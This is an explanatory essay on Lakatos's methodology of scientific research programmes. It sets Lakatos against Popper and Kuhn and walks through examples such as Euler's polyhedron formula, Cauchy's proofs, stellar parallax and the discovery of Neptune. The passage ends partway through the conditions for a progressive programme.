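# Lakatos's research programmes and how minority ideas become scientific consensus

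## Why did Lakatos think that scientists rightly keep refuted theories?

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science who became Professor of Logic at the London School of Economics. His best-known claim is that science consists of competing research programmes, each a series of theories that share the same central claims and a common way of developing them. He thought a scientific revolution happens when a programme that keeps predicting new facts overtakes one that has stopped doing so.

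That account bears on how, in any science, a view that few specialists hold becomes one that nearly all of them teach. The consensus in a field is what most of its specialists accept and teach at a given time. A minority position is one that few of them hold, and it is fringe when most of the others think it not worth working on. A position can be minority or fringe whether or not it is true. In 1550, the idea that the Earth moves was a minority position, as were many ideas that are now forgotten.

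Lakatos came to the subject through politics. As a young communist, he drew up lists of untrustworthy university teachers for Hungary's Ministry of Education while his party built a Stalinist state. That state sent him to a prison camp in 1950, and in November 1956, after Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising, he walked across the border into Austria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he later wanted a test for science that would exclude Soviet Marxism. He thought other people needed such a test too. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he reminded his radio audience that the Catholic Church had excommunicated Copernicans and the Communist Party had persecuted Mendelian geneticists, both on the ground that the doctrines were pseudoscience.

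### Popper's test

Karl Popper, the philosopher whose department Lakatos joined in 1960, had already proposed a test. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traced it to Vienna after the First World War, when he and his friends were arguing about Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology". For admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler, he wrote, "the world was full of verifications of the theory", and whatever happened confirmed it.

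Einstein's theory of gravitation looked different. It implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, and Arthur Eddington's observations during a 1919 eclipse supported this prediction. The result thrilled Popper and his fellow students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that it mattered to him that the theory had testable implications that could have turned out false, and that this would have counted against the theory.

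Popper's criterion follows from this contrast. A theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, which means that someone can specify an observation that would prove it wrong. The criterion rests on the fact that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, while one black swan refutes the claim. He also concluded that an honest scientist should state beforehand which result would make her give up her theory. If that result arrives, she should not rescue the theory with an ad hoc change, one made only to absorb the difficulty and with no further testable consequences.

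Lakatos admired Popper's criterion but thought that it condemned most of the best science ever done. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew that it could not properly explain the moon's motion. Later they found that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts in a way that Newton's laws did not predict. They kept using Newton's theory for decades before Einstein's theory explained the shift. Lakatos suspected that some Newtonians would have been as stumped as some Marxists if Popper had asked them what experimental result would make them abandon their theory.

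So either the astronomers were unscientific or Popper was wrong about what good scientists do. Lakatos thought Popper was wrong, in good part because of a point of logic older than Popper's criterion.

### Which assumption takes the blame?

This point comes from Pierre Duhem (1861–1916), a French physicist who also wrote on the history and philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, his best-known work in philosophy concerns the relation between theory and experiment. Duhem held that an experiment in physics "can never condemn an isolated hypothesis", only a whole group of hypotheses together. Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, found the thesis in an 1894 article, twelve years before the book that made it famous, and judged it truly novel at that date. Gillies, another philosopher of science, thinks it is perhaps Duhem's most important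 contribution to the field.

Let C be the core claim a scientist wants to test, A all the auxiliary assumptions she needs to derive a prediction from it, and O the predicted observation.

1. If C and A are both true, then O.
2. Not O.
3. Therefore C is false, or at least one of the assumptions in A is false.

A general theory almost never yields a prediction by itself. Newton's laws, for example, imply nothing about what anyone will see in tonight's sky until an astronomer adds the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. If the prediction fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the theory or one of these added assumptions is wrong.

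Stellar parallax is the classic example. If the Earth orbits the sun, astronomers observing from opposite ends of the orbit should see nearer stars shift against more distant ones, just as a finger held in front of your face shifts against the background when you look at it with one eye and then the other. Copernicus published his sun-centred theory in 1543, but nobody saw this shift for nearly three centuries. In the scheme above, C is the claim that the Earth orbits the sun. A includes the assumption that the nearest stars are close enough, and the instruments good enough, for the shift to be visible. O is the predicted shift, which astronomers did not see, so they had not-O.

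The false assumption was in A. The stars are so far away that the shift is tiny, and astronomers first detected it in 1838, with better telescopes and measuring techniques. By then they had long accepted the Earth's motion as fact. If the Copernicans had followed the rule that scientists must abandon a theory when a prediction fails, they would have given up a true claim because of a wrong guess about distance.

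The example relies on hindsight. The Copernicans turned out to be right about the Earth, but that does not show that they had good grounds in 1600 for blaming the distance of the stars. Anyone can defend any theory this way, as Lakatos illustrated with a story about a thread. Suppose a law predicts that the thread will break under any load above one pound, but it holds a two-pound iron weight. We could give up the law. We could also propose that this thread was damp and therefore stronger, that the scales were wrong, or that a magnet in the laboratory ceiling was pulling the weight upwards. We could even propose that the thread did break, and that revolutionary laboratory assistants misreported it because the professor was a bourgeois liberal. Lakatos accepted Duhem's claim that no experiment can refute a single hypothesis in isolation. But he rejected a stronger claim, which he associated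 with the American philosopher W. V. Quine, that there is no rational way to choose among the repairs.

Sometimes a theory appears to be refuted because the accepted facts are wrong. In the nineteenth century, William Prout's followers held that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen, so every atomic weight should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. The chemist Jean Stas measured chlorine at 35.5. This counted against Prout only if the chemists' purifying procedures had isolated a single uniform element, but chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights near 35 and 37. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) used the case to argue that such a conflict is between the theory being tested and the theory used to interpret the measurement, and that the experimenter decides which of the two to treat as fact.

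Lakatos concluded that Popper had confused refuting a theory with rejecting it. A refutation shows that something in the whole body of assumptions needs repair, but scientists need a better theory before they reject the old one. On this view, Mercury's orbit may have refuted Newton's theory, but only Einstein's theory gave astronomers a reason to reject it.

Popper recognized these difficulties. He wrote that nobody can ever conclusively disprove a theory, and even that some dogmatism is useful, since scientists who drop a theory at the first setback never learn how strong it was. Lakatos read the remark about dogmatism as a reluctant admission that did not fit the rest of Popper's philosophy. That seems fair with regard to Popper's rule that scientists must name in advance the results that would refute their theory, because he never withdrew it.

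Lakatos still needed a limit on when scientists may keep a refuted theory. If they may always protect its central claims (its "hard core") by changing the assumptions around them (its "protective belt"), then so may Marxists, who in his view had mostly done just that since their predictions failed. He answered that keeping a refuted theory is reasonable as long as the repairs lead to new predictions and some of those come true.

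### Kuhn and the charge of mob psychology

Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, had reached the same objection to Popper by studying the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he argued that a mature science has a paradigm, a framework of theory, methods and model solutions that its specialists share and from which they learn what a good problem looks like. Most research is what Kuhn called normal science, in which scientists solve puzzles within the paradigm without questioning it. If they fail to solve a puzzle, "only the practitioner is blamed, not his tools". They at first treat an observation that conflicts with the paradigm as an anomaly and do not abandon the theory. If important anomalies persist for long enough, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows when the community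 adopts a new paradigm.

The clearest crisis Kuhn knew of was in atomic physics. From 1913, physicists made one discovery after another with Niels Bohr's quantum model of the atom, although they knew that it contradicted other parts of physics. From 1922, they became convinced that nothing like their existing technique could solve three problems: the helium atom, a puzzling way that magnetic fields split spectral lines, and the dispersion of light. They tried wilder and wilder versions of the theory. Barely three years later, matrix mechanics, the first form of modern quantum mechanics, ended the crisis.

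Lakatos agreed with Kuhn that scientists hold on to theories through a great deal of contrary evidence, but he rejected Kuhn's account of how they give them up. Kuhn had called changing paradigms "a conversion experience that cannot be forced", and had argued that each paradigm brings its own standards. Lakatos inferred that on Kuhn's view there is no standard for comparing an old paradigm with a new one, so a scientific revolution becomes "a matter for mob psychology". He wrote that if even physicists can judge a theory only by the number, faith and vocal energy of its supporters, then "truth lies in power". His alarm is understandable, since he had lived under a party that held official views on genetics.

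Kuhn replied, plainly annoyed, in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, the 1970 volume that also contains Lakatos's attack. He wrote that scientists do have good reasons for preferring one theory to another, including the familiar ones of accuracy, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. But these are values and cannot work as rules. One theory may be simpler and its rival more accurate, so two competent people who care about both qualities can choose differently without either making a mistake. A mob, however, rejects the values its members ordinarily share. Kuhn thought that scientists who did this would put an end to their science, and he saw the Soviet campaign against genetics as an example.

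This reply shows that the word "mob" is unfair, but a real disagreement remains. Kuhn denied that any rule settles the choice between rival theories, while Lakatos believed he had found an objective standard, by which a revolution is reasonable when a progressing programme replaces a degenerating one.

### Working on a view and accepting it

Kuhn also argued in his reply that some scientists must take up a new theory early, when the choice is riskiest, or nobody will develop it far enough to persuade the rest. Most of these early choices turn out to be wrong, and a field would collapse if everyone made them. A healthy community therefore spreads the risk, with a few members working on minority theories while most stay with the established one.

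To understand this, we have to separate two meanings of "choosing a theory". Scientists pursue a theory when they work on it, and they accept it when they treat it as the best supported view. A physicist can spend ten years on an idea that she thinks will probably fail, because success would matter so much, and she can accept many theories that she will never work on.

Scientists can therefore be right to keep a refuted theory for more than one reason. Nearly all astronomers went on accepting Newton's theory despite the Mercury anomaly, and their defence is that no rival did better. Copernicus's early followers were a small group pursuing a theory that most of their colleagues did not accept. Their defence has to be that the theory was promising enough to deserve the work, which is a lower standard. Lakatos was talking about pursuit when he asked for leniency towards "budding programmes"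 because they may need decades to get going. He was also talking about pursuit when he allowed that a scientist can honestly go on working to revive a degenerating programme, as long as the record of its failures stays public. A minority view that becomes the consensus, however, has to go from being pursued by a few scientists to being accepted by most.

Lakatos said that when one programme is progressing and its rival is degenerating, "scientists tend to join the progressive programme", and he called this the rationale of scientific revolutions. This can be read as a description of how minority views win, which historians can check against what scientists did. It can also be read as a standard for when a minority view deserves to win, which no amount of contrary behaviour by scientists would refute. A programme can lose even if it deserves to win. Mendelian genetics, for example, lost its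 place in Soviet biology through persecution, and Lakatos conceded that no theory of rationality would ever explain why.

Lakatos insisted that a theory's worth does not depend on how many people believe it. A statement can be pseudoscience even if everyone accepts it and valuable science even if no one does, so a dissenter is not wrong merely because he is alone. But even a correct standard of merit does not by itself explain how an idea spreads. It can explain how minority views become consensus only if scientists notice when a programme is making progress, and give that progress more weight than the age, rank and number of the people on either side.

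## How can counterexamples improve an idea instead of ending it?

Lakatos worked out how a good repair differs from a bad one while writing about mathematics, before he wrote about physics. His 1959 Cambridge thesis became four articles in 1963–64 and, after his death, the book *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). In this dialogue, a teacher and very bright pupils named after Greek letters argue about a single claim in geometry. The footnotes record which mathematicians made the same moves, and when.

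In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) attacked formalism, his name for the view that identifies mathematics with finished systems of axioms and their theorems. He argued that mathematics grows through "the incessant improvement of guesses by speculation and criticism". This resembles Popper's account of how knowledge grows, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought Popper had wrongly exempted mathematics from that account.

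### Euler's conjecture and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a relation between the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F): V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler tried the formula on prisms, pyramids and other solids. He admitted he had no strict proof, but thought so many successes put it beyond doubt.

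Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a proof in 1811, which the teacher presents to the class. With a cube, it goes like this:

1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and its surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The flat network has one face fewer than the cube, so V − E + F should now be 1, and it is: 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change. The cube's five remaining squares need five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
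3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Taking one away removes either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, and in both cases the total stays the same. For the cube, four of the nine removals take one edge and five take two.
4. One triangle remains, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The total was therefore 1 all along for the flat network, and 2 for the cube.

The argument doesn't seem to depend on the solid being a cube. Ernest de Jonquières, a French mathematician, wrote in 1890 that all indecision should have disappeared in 1811. But the pupils in Lakatos's dialogue doubt each of the first three steps, and the teacher cheerfully says that he isn't sure of them either. He uses "proof" for a thought experiment that breaks a claim into smaller claims, or lemmas. This is useful because critics can then test each lemma as well as the original claim.

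### Local and global counterexamples

Gamma, one of the pupils, objects to the third step. If you remove a triangle from the middle of the network, you remove a face but no edge or corner, so the total falls by one. The lemma is therefore false, but the formula still holds for the cube. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, meaning one that refutes a lemma, while a global counterexample refutes the conjecture itself.

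The teacher repairs the lemma by saying that one must remove triangles from the boundary. Gamma then removes boundary triangles in a bad order and ends up with two separate triangles, for which the total is 6 − 6 + 2 = 2. The teacher now says only that some order works. This is true for the solids to which the first step applies, but Lakatos credits the first proof of it to H. Reichardt in 1941, 130 years after Cauchy. These repairs improve the proof without changing the formula or excluding any example from the conjecture.

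Other shapes break the formula:

| Shape | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube standing on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Picture frame with ring-shaped front and back | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

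The two picture frames occupy the same space. On the mitred one, diagonal joints at the corners divide the front and back into four pieces each. On the other, the front and back are each a single face with a hole in it.

Simon Lhuilier published the hollow cube, the picture frame and the small cube on the larger one in 1812–13, within two years of Cauchy's proof. Johann Hessel added the joined tetrahedra in 1832. Both men got the idea of a solid within a solid from seeing one crystal enclosed in another in mineral collections.

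### What to do with a monster

Gamma wants to surrender, arguing that a single counterexample refutes the conjecture and the class should scrap it and start again. Popper's rule for scientists is similar. But the formula works for a great many solids, and the class won't learn why if it surrenders.

Delta refuses to accept the hollow cube as a polyhedron and calls it a monster. He now defines a polyhedron as a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. When another pupil, Alpha, produces the joined tetrahedra, which form one surface, Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. When Alpha produces the picture frame, Delta adds a condition about the planes that cut through it. Alpha suggests that he simply define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, since then nobody would need to investigate further. Richard Baltzer had come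 close to this in 1860, when he proposed calling the solids that break the formula "non-genuine" polyhedra.

Lakatos called Delta's method monster-barring. The theorem is still worded "for all polyhedra", but "polyhedron" covers fewer and fewer shapes. The method has some merit, because whether a shape refutes the conjecture does depend on what the word means. Some of the definitions were also useful. August Möbius's rule that two faces meet at each edge, introduced in 1865 to exclude the joined tetrahedra, passed into modern textbooks. Lakatos complained that the textbooks print the rule without mentioning the counterexample that prompted it.

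Another pupil, Rho, accepts the monsters as polyhedra but counts them differently. Johannes Kepler had described a spiky solid, the "urchin", whose faces are twelve five-pointed stars, which gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Rho instead counts the sixty small triangles on its surface as the faces, and gets 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. For the small cube on the larger one, he adds hidden edges joining the corners of the small square to those of the large one, which gives 16 − 28 + 14 = 2. Lakatos called this monster-adjustment. The method fails for the ring-faced picture frame, because adding the same hidden edges turns it into the mitred frame and lowers the total from 2 to 0. Jonquières, who used hidden edges to save the formula from the stacked cubes, had to exclude the picture frame by definition.

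The strangest case is Louis Poinsot, who pointed out in 1809 that some star-shaped solids break Euler's formula. In 1858 he wrote that it holds for every polyhedron, including star-shaped ones, without mentioning that he had changed his mind. The 1858 paper opens by reducing all polyhedra to ones with triangular faces, from which Lakatos inferred that Poinsot had come to see the star-shaped solids as made up of triangles.

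Beta admits the exceptions and lists them. He says the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". Lakatos called this exception-barring. But nobody knows when the list is complete. Lhuilier and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, believed that theirs was, but they had missed the joined tetrahedra. To be safe, Beta then limits the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This excludes too much, since the formula also holds for an L-shaped block, which is not convex (12 − 18 + 8 = 2). He also hasn't used Cauchy's proof, so he can't explain why the formula fails for the exceptions.

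The teacher starts from the proof and asks which lemma each monster breaks. If you cut one face out of the picture frame, you cannot stretch the rest flat, so step 1 fails. He makes step 1 a condition by restricting the formula to "simple" polyhedra, which can be flattened after a face is removed. This also excludes the hollow cube and the joined tetrahedra. The small cube on the larger one is simple, however, and still gives 3. It breaks step 2, because the top of the larger cube is a ring, and a single cut from its inner edge to its outer edge leaves it in one piece. The teacher adds a second condition, that any cut across a face must divide it in two. Lakatos called this method lemma-incorporation. The resulting theorem covers the L-shaped block as well as the convex solids, and each of its conditions is there because the proof needs it.

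Then Gamma offers a cylinder. It has three faces (top, bottom and side), two circular edges and no corners, so the total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. You can flatten it after removing the top. It also meets the second condition trivially, since without corners it has no diagonals to cut along. It therefore refutes the theorem but none of the listed lemmas, so the theorem does not follow from them. Cauchy had relied on an unstated assumption, that cutting along diagonals always turns the network into triangles. Lakatos called such an assumption a hidden lemma. Under his full method, which he named proofs and refutations, mathematicians should try to prove and refute the same conjecture at once. If a counterexample refutes the conjecture but none of the stated lemmas, they should look for the hidden lemma and add it as a condition. If it refutes only a lemma, they should replace that lemma with a better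 one.

Meanwhile, the class has both a proof of the conjecture and a counterexample to it. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, but none of the pupils draws arbitrary conclusions from this one. Baskent (2025), in *"Proofs and Refutations", non-classically and game theoretically*, argues that Lakatos's mathematicians are in effect reasoning with a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Astronomers were in a similar position when they kept using Newton's theory even though it did not fully account for Mercury's orbit.

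### Shrinking a claim and extending it

Nearly all these repairs narrow the conjecture. Monster-barring does so covertly, exception-barring does so openly, and lemma-incorporation usually gives up less than either. Monster-adjustment keeps every solid under the old formula, but it prevents mathematicians from learning anything from them. If mathematicians only added conditions, they would eventually reach the empty statement that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds.

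The ring-faced picture frame shows what the conditions lose. It breaks both of them, and yet 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this points to a deeper problem, which is to find how V, E and F are related in all polyhedra. For solids in which exactly two faces meet at each edge, the faces around each corner form a single ring, and no faces pass through one another, the answer is

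V − E + F = 2S − 2T + R,

where S is the number of separate surfaces, T the number of tunnels, and R the number of holes in faces. The hollow cube has two surfaces, so the total is 4. The mitred frame has one surface and a tunnel, which gives 0. The ring-faced frame also has a hole in its front and another in its back, which bring the total back up to 2. Lhuilier's monsters are now ordinary cases of a law that covers far more than Euler's did. To get there, mathematicians needed a new idea about surfaces and not just another condition. Lakatos later drew a similar line in empirical science, between changes that only absorb a difficulty and changes that predict something new.

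### Cauchy's other theorem

Lakatos's second main example comes from the study of infinite sums. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if you add up infinitely many continuous functions, and the sum converges at every point, then the sum is also continuous. A continuous function is, roughly, one whose graph has no jumps. Mathematicians soon had an exception:

sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

Every term is a smooth wave, but the sum is the straight line x/2 until x reaches π, where it falls suddenly from π/2 to −π/2. Niels Henrik Abel, who discussed this series in 1826, responded by exception-barring. He restricted the theorem to power series, which are sums of powers of x, because he could prove it for them.

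In 1847 Philipp Seidel re-examined Cauchy's proof. Cauchy had split the sum into its first n terms and a remainder. The first n terms add up to a continuous function, and the remainder is tiny if n is large enough, so the whole sum seems unable to jump. But this works only if the same n makes the remainder tiny at every point near x. In the series above, the closer x gets to π, the more terms you need, without limit. Seidel had found the hidden lemma, which is close to what mathematicians now call uniform convergence. With that condition, the theorem is true.

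Lakatos blamed the 26-year delay on the belief that a proof either establishes its theorem or is worthless. People who believed this could list exceptions or reject the theorem, but had no reason to look for anything of value in a faulty proof. Lakatos thought Seidel's attitude, "that a proof can be respectable without being flawless", was revolutionary in 1847.

Lakatos later argued that Cauchy, who reasoned with infinitely small quantities, may have meant something stronger by "converges". If so, his theorem was true as he intended it, and Abel's series was a poor refutation of it. Seidel still got an important new concept out of the old proof by asking how it could fail.

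### Does mathematics generally grow this way?

Lakatos is inconsistent about how widely his claim applies. His introduction is about informal mathematics in general, but the teacher in his dialogue says that proving improves a conjecture mainly in young, growing theories, and that in mature ones the theorem may be exactly what people first guessed. In their introduction to a centenary volume, *Proofs and Research Programmes*, Frigg, Alexander and colleagues (2025) ask whether polyhedra are too much like the objects of empirical science to represent mathematics as a whole. We can pick up a wooden picture frame and count its edges, but we can't do that with an infinite series, so Seidel's case partly answers their question. Still, two examples that Lakatos chose himself cannot support a thesis about all mathematics.

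In an essay in the same volume, the British philosopher Philip Kitcher says he admires *Proofs and Refutations* and agrees that philosophers should study how mathematics grows. But he thinks Lakatos's framework of conjecture and refutation is too narrow, because many of the largest advances did not begin with a counterexample.

One of Kitcher's cases is the square roots of negative numbers. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians had a method for solving cubic equations. For x³ − 15x − 4 = 0, it produces an expression containing √(−121), even though 4 is a solution. Rafael Bombelli worked out rules for calculating with such expressions and showed that the unwanted parts cancel. He called the new expressions "subtle and useless", since for his purpose they helped only if you already knew the answer. They later turned out to connect exponential functions with trigonometric ones. In the nineteenth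 century, William Rowan Hamilton extended the number system further by giving up the rule that xy = yx, though no one had refuted ordinary arithmetic. Kitcher thinks mathematicians judge such extensions by what they lead to, which may be solutions to old problems, help for physicists, or just pleasure.

The history of the calculus is also awkward for Lakatos. Newton and Leibniz treated very small quantities sometimes as positive and sometimes as zero. Bishop Berkeley exposed this inconsistency in 1734, but most mathematicians kept using the calculus. They knew that careless work with infinite series could "prove" that −1 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, and they threw such results away. According to Kitcher, they turned to clarifying limits and convergence only when the confusion began to interfere with solving problems, and Cauchy, Abel and Seidel worked in that later stage. So Lakatos seems to be right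 about how mathematicians repaired the calculus, but his method does little to explain why they had wanted the calculus, or why they were right to use it for so long before the repair.

Corfield (2002), in *Argumentation and the mathematical process*, similarly credits Lakatos with the first steps towards explaining how mathematical theories change, but thinks the method of proofs and refutations explains only changes to a concept's definition, not more fundamental kinds of development.

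There is also a dispute about whether the process ever stops. John Worrall and Elie Zahar, who edited Lakatos's book, insisted that modern rigorous proofs are not fallible in any serious sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees, but only because mathematicians have decided not to stretch the logical terms as Gamma stretches "polyhedron". It adds that a rigorous proof shows only that the theorem is true if the axioms are. It seems right that a counterexample can still overturn an informal proof, or lead people to doubt an axiom or prefer another definition, but cannot overturn a formal derivation that contains no mistake.

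### From a classroom to a community

Several of the pupils in Lakatos's dialogue change their minds within the hour, and even Delta, the monster-barrer, comes round to the teacher's method. Real communities are slower to change their minds. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes has developed the dialogue into an account of what mathematicians do with each other's arguments. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), she describes a deductive proof as a conversation between a Prover, who tries to show that a conclusion follows, and a Skeptic, who checks that each step is valid and clear. Unlike Lakatos's Refuter, who tries to defeat the claim, the Skeptic loses nothing by being persuaded.

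Her 2025 chapter in Frigg and colleagues' volume compares the two models and how each mixes cooperation with opposition. She says that Lakatos was interested in how concepts develop and disregarded individuals, while her account is mainly about people and their interactions. In a summary for the Collège de France, she finds Provers and Skeptics in peer review and in collaborations between mathematicians who disagree. This matters for consensus because, according to *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (2015), mathematicians recognize an argument as a proof only after trustworthy experts have scrutinized it enough. A good objection can therefore have no effect if the experts ignore it.

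That is roughly what happened to Lhuilier. In 1826–27, more than a decade after he had published his exceptions, August Leopold Crelle claimed in a textbook to prove that the formula holds for all polyhedra. Hessel learned only after submitting his own paper that Lhuilier's had anticipated most of it. He published anyway, because he thought that recent authors who ignored the exceptions, including Crelle, who edited the journal, needed to be told again. Poinsot still did not know about the picture frame in 1858, and Jonquières was still barring it in 1890.

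For years, the few people who knew that the formula had exceptions were in a sense a minority, since textbooks said it had none. The dialogue gives a good account of how the others could respond, by defining the objection away, working around it, or using it to find the flaw in the proof. It also suggests judging whether a group is learning by whether its theorems explain more after the repair than before.

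But Lhuilier and Crelle were working on the same conjecture, and neither had a rival theory of polyhedra to defend. Once they agreed on which shapes were polyhedra, they could settle the matter by counting vertices, edges and faces. Accepting the picture frame as a polyhedron meant adding a condition to Euler's formula or looking for a more general one, but mathematicians could keep Cauchy's proof for the simple cases. Astronomers who accepted that the Earth moves had to give up the theory that nearly all their colleagues taught, at a time when no observation could settle the question for both sides.

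## What is a research programme, and when is it progressing?

Both sides in the dispute over the Earth's motion could repair their theories when an observation contradicted them, and Lakatos wanted a way to tell whose repairs were better. He therefore judged series of theories instead of single ones, asking what each new version had gained over the last. In his chapter for Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, he called it a category mistake to describe a single theory as scientific.

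### The parts of a programme

The hard core of a research programme is the set of central claims that all its theories share. In Newton's programme, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, members of the programme keep the hard core and change the auxiliary assumptions, which form the protective belt. In Newtonian astronomy, the belt includes the number, masses and positions of the planets, and the theories that astronomers use to interpret what they see.

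Newton was willing to change that last part too. In September 1694 he visited John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, some of whose data contradicted Newton's theory of the moon. As Lakatos told the story, Newton explained how to reinterpret the data, and Flamsteed obeyed. Newton also taught him a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, and Flamsteed corrected his figures again. Lakatos suspected that their later feud began with Flamsteed's humiliation at being corrected by a man who made no observations himself.

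A heuristic is a guide to research, and a programme has two. The negative heuristic forbids blaming failed predictions on the hard core. The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for building and improving the programme's theories. Followers of Descartes, for example, held that bodies move only because other bodies push them. Their negative heuristic discouraged work on any force that, like Newton's gravitation, seemed to act across empty space. Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses was a difficulty for them, and their positive heuristic encouraged them to look for an arrangement of pushes that would produce ellipses.

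### Newton's models

Lakatos's main example of a positive heuristic is the order in which, by his account, Newton built his models of the solar system:

1. The sun is a fixed point, and a single planet, also a point, moves around it. With this model Newton derived his inverse-square law from Kepler's ellipse.
2. The sun and the planet both move around their common centre of gravity.
3. There are several planets, but only the sun pulls on them.
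4. The sun and planets are balls instead of points.
5. The balls spin and wobble.
6. The planets also pull on one another.
7. The planets bulge instead of being perfectly round.

Newton made the early changes for theoretical reasons, not because of observations. His third law implies that if the sun pulls on a planet, the planet pulls equally hard on the sun, so the sun cannot stay still as it does in the first model. He replaced points with balls because a point with mass would be infinitely dense. Lakatos wrote that only at the sixth model did Newton start to look more anxiously at the facts, many of which did not fit.

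Newton must have known that his first models were false, and roughly what would replace them, so he learned little when one of them didn't match observations. Lakatos concluded that scientists in a strong programme use its positive heuristic to choose their problems. They list the anomalies and put them aside, hoping to turn them into successes later. Their hardest problems are often mathematical.

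The history is less certain than the list suggests. Lakatos held that the mathematics of the fourth model delayed Newton's *Principia* by more than a decade, and denied that Newton was waiting for better data. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had said that Newton put his theory in a drawer because it disagreed with observation, and published only after a French expedition had corrected the accepted size of the Earth. Many historians now think Newton did not arrive at universal gravitation until the mid-1680s, shortly before he published it in 1687, in which case there was no long delay to explain. The order of the models still makes sense as a plan for solving the problem, whether or not Newton followed it step by step.

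According to Lakatos, Newton despised people like Robert Hooke, who had come upon a first crude model and thought it was a discovery. Whether or not this is fair to Hooke, someone can have the right idea early and still have no programme, because he has no plan for developing it. Stories about neglected pioneers often blur this distinction.

### Two planets that misbehaved

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and by the 1840s it had clearly strayed from its calculated path. Following the negative heuristic, Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's laws and assumed instead that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Each calculated where that planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, the first night of his search, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

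Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, proposing in 1859 that one or more unseen bodies inside its orbit caused the drift in the planet's closest point to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet there, which they named Vulcan, and never found it. His two proposals used the same heuristic and the same laws, and neither was more reasonable than the other in advance. Lakatos's account therefore has to distinguish them by their results.

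Some astronomers broke the negative heuristic by proposing changes to Newton's law itself. In 1747 Alexis Clairaut, one of the leading Newtonians in France, calculated that the law explained only about half of a slow rotation in the moon's orbit, and proposed adding a term to it. Two years later he found that he had stopped his calculation too early and that the original law was enough. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed raising the exponent in the law from 2 to about 2.00000016, which would account for the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. Later work on the moon's motion ruled this out.

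Cases like these support a common criticism of Lakatos, that scientists do change hard cores in practice. His own example of Prout's claim about the atomic weights of pure elements seems to support it too. Chemists assumed that chemical methods could always separate two pure elements. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school dropped this assumption, since two kinds of atom can behave identically in every reaction yet differ in weight. Prout's claim kept its wording, but the meaning of "pure element" changed, much as the pupils had changed the meaning of "polyhedron". Lakatos described this as a change in the programme itself.

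He could reply that anyone who changes the hard core has started a new programme. But this would make the rule true by definition, and it's odd to say that Clairaut left the Newtonian programme for two years and then came back. Lakatos also granted in a footnote that a hard core develops slowly by trial and error, but said he would not discuss how. The unclear boundaries matter because he judged whole series of theories, so two people who disagree about where a programme begins and ends can apply the same test and reach different verdicts. Supporters of continental drift, for example, changed their ideas so much that it is hard to say whether they had one programme or several.

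A weaker version of the rule survives the criticism. Astronomers did nearly always change the belt first, and they had a good reason. Newton's laws had explained so much that an error in the list of planets was usually more likely than an error in the laws, so the choice was not simply a decision to protect the core.

### The conditions for progress

Write C for the hard core and A₁, A₂ and so on for successive versions of the belt. The theories in the programme are then T₁ = C + A₁, T₂ = C + A₂, and so on. The step from T₁ to T₂ has to meet three conditions:

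1. T₂ explains everything that T₁ successfully explained, within the limits of observational error.
2. T₂ also predicts some novel fact, one that T₁ made improbable or even ruled out.
3. Some of these new predictions are confirmed.

A series that meets the first two conditions is theoretically progressive. If it meets the third as well, it is also empirically progressive. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise.

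For Uranus, T₁ is Newton's laws plus the seven known planets, and T₂ adds an eighth with a particular mass and orbit. T₂ explains everything T₁ explained, as well as the path of Uranus. It also predicts that a telescope pointed at a certain place will show a planet nobody had recognised before, and Galle saw it.

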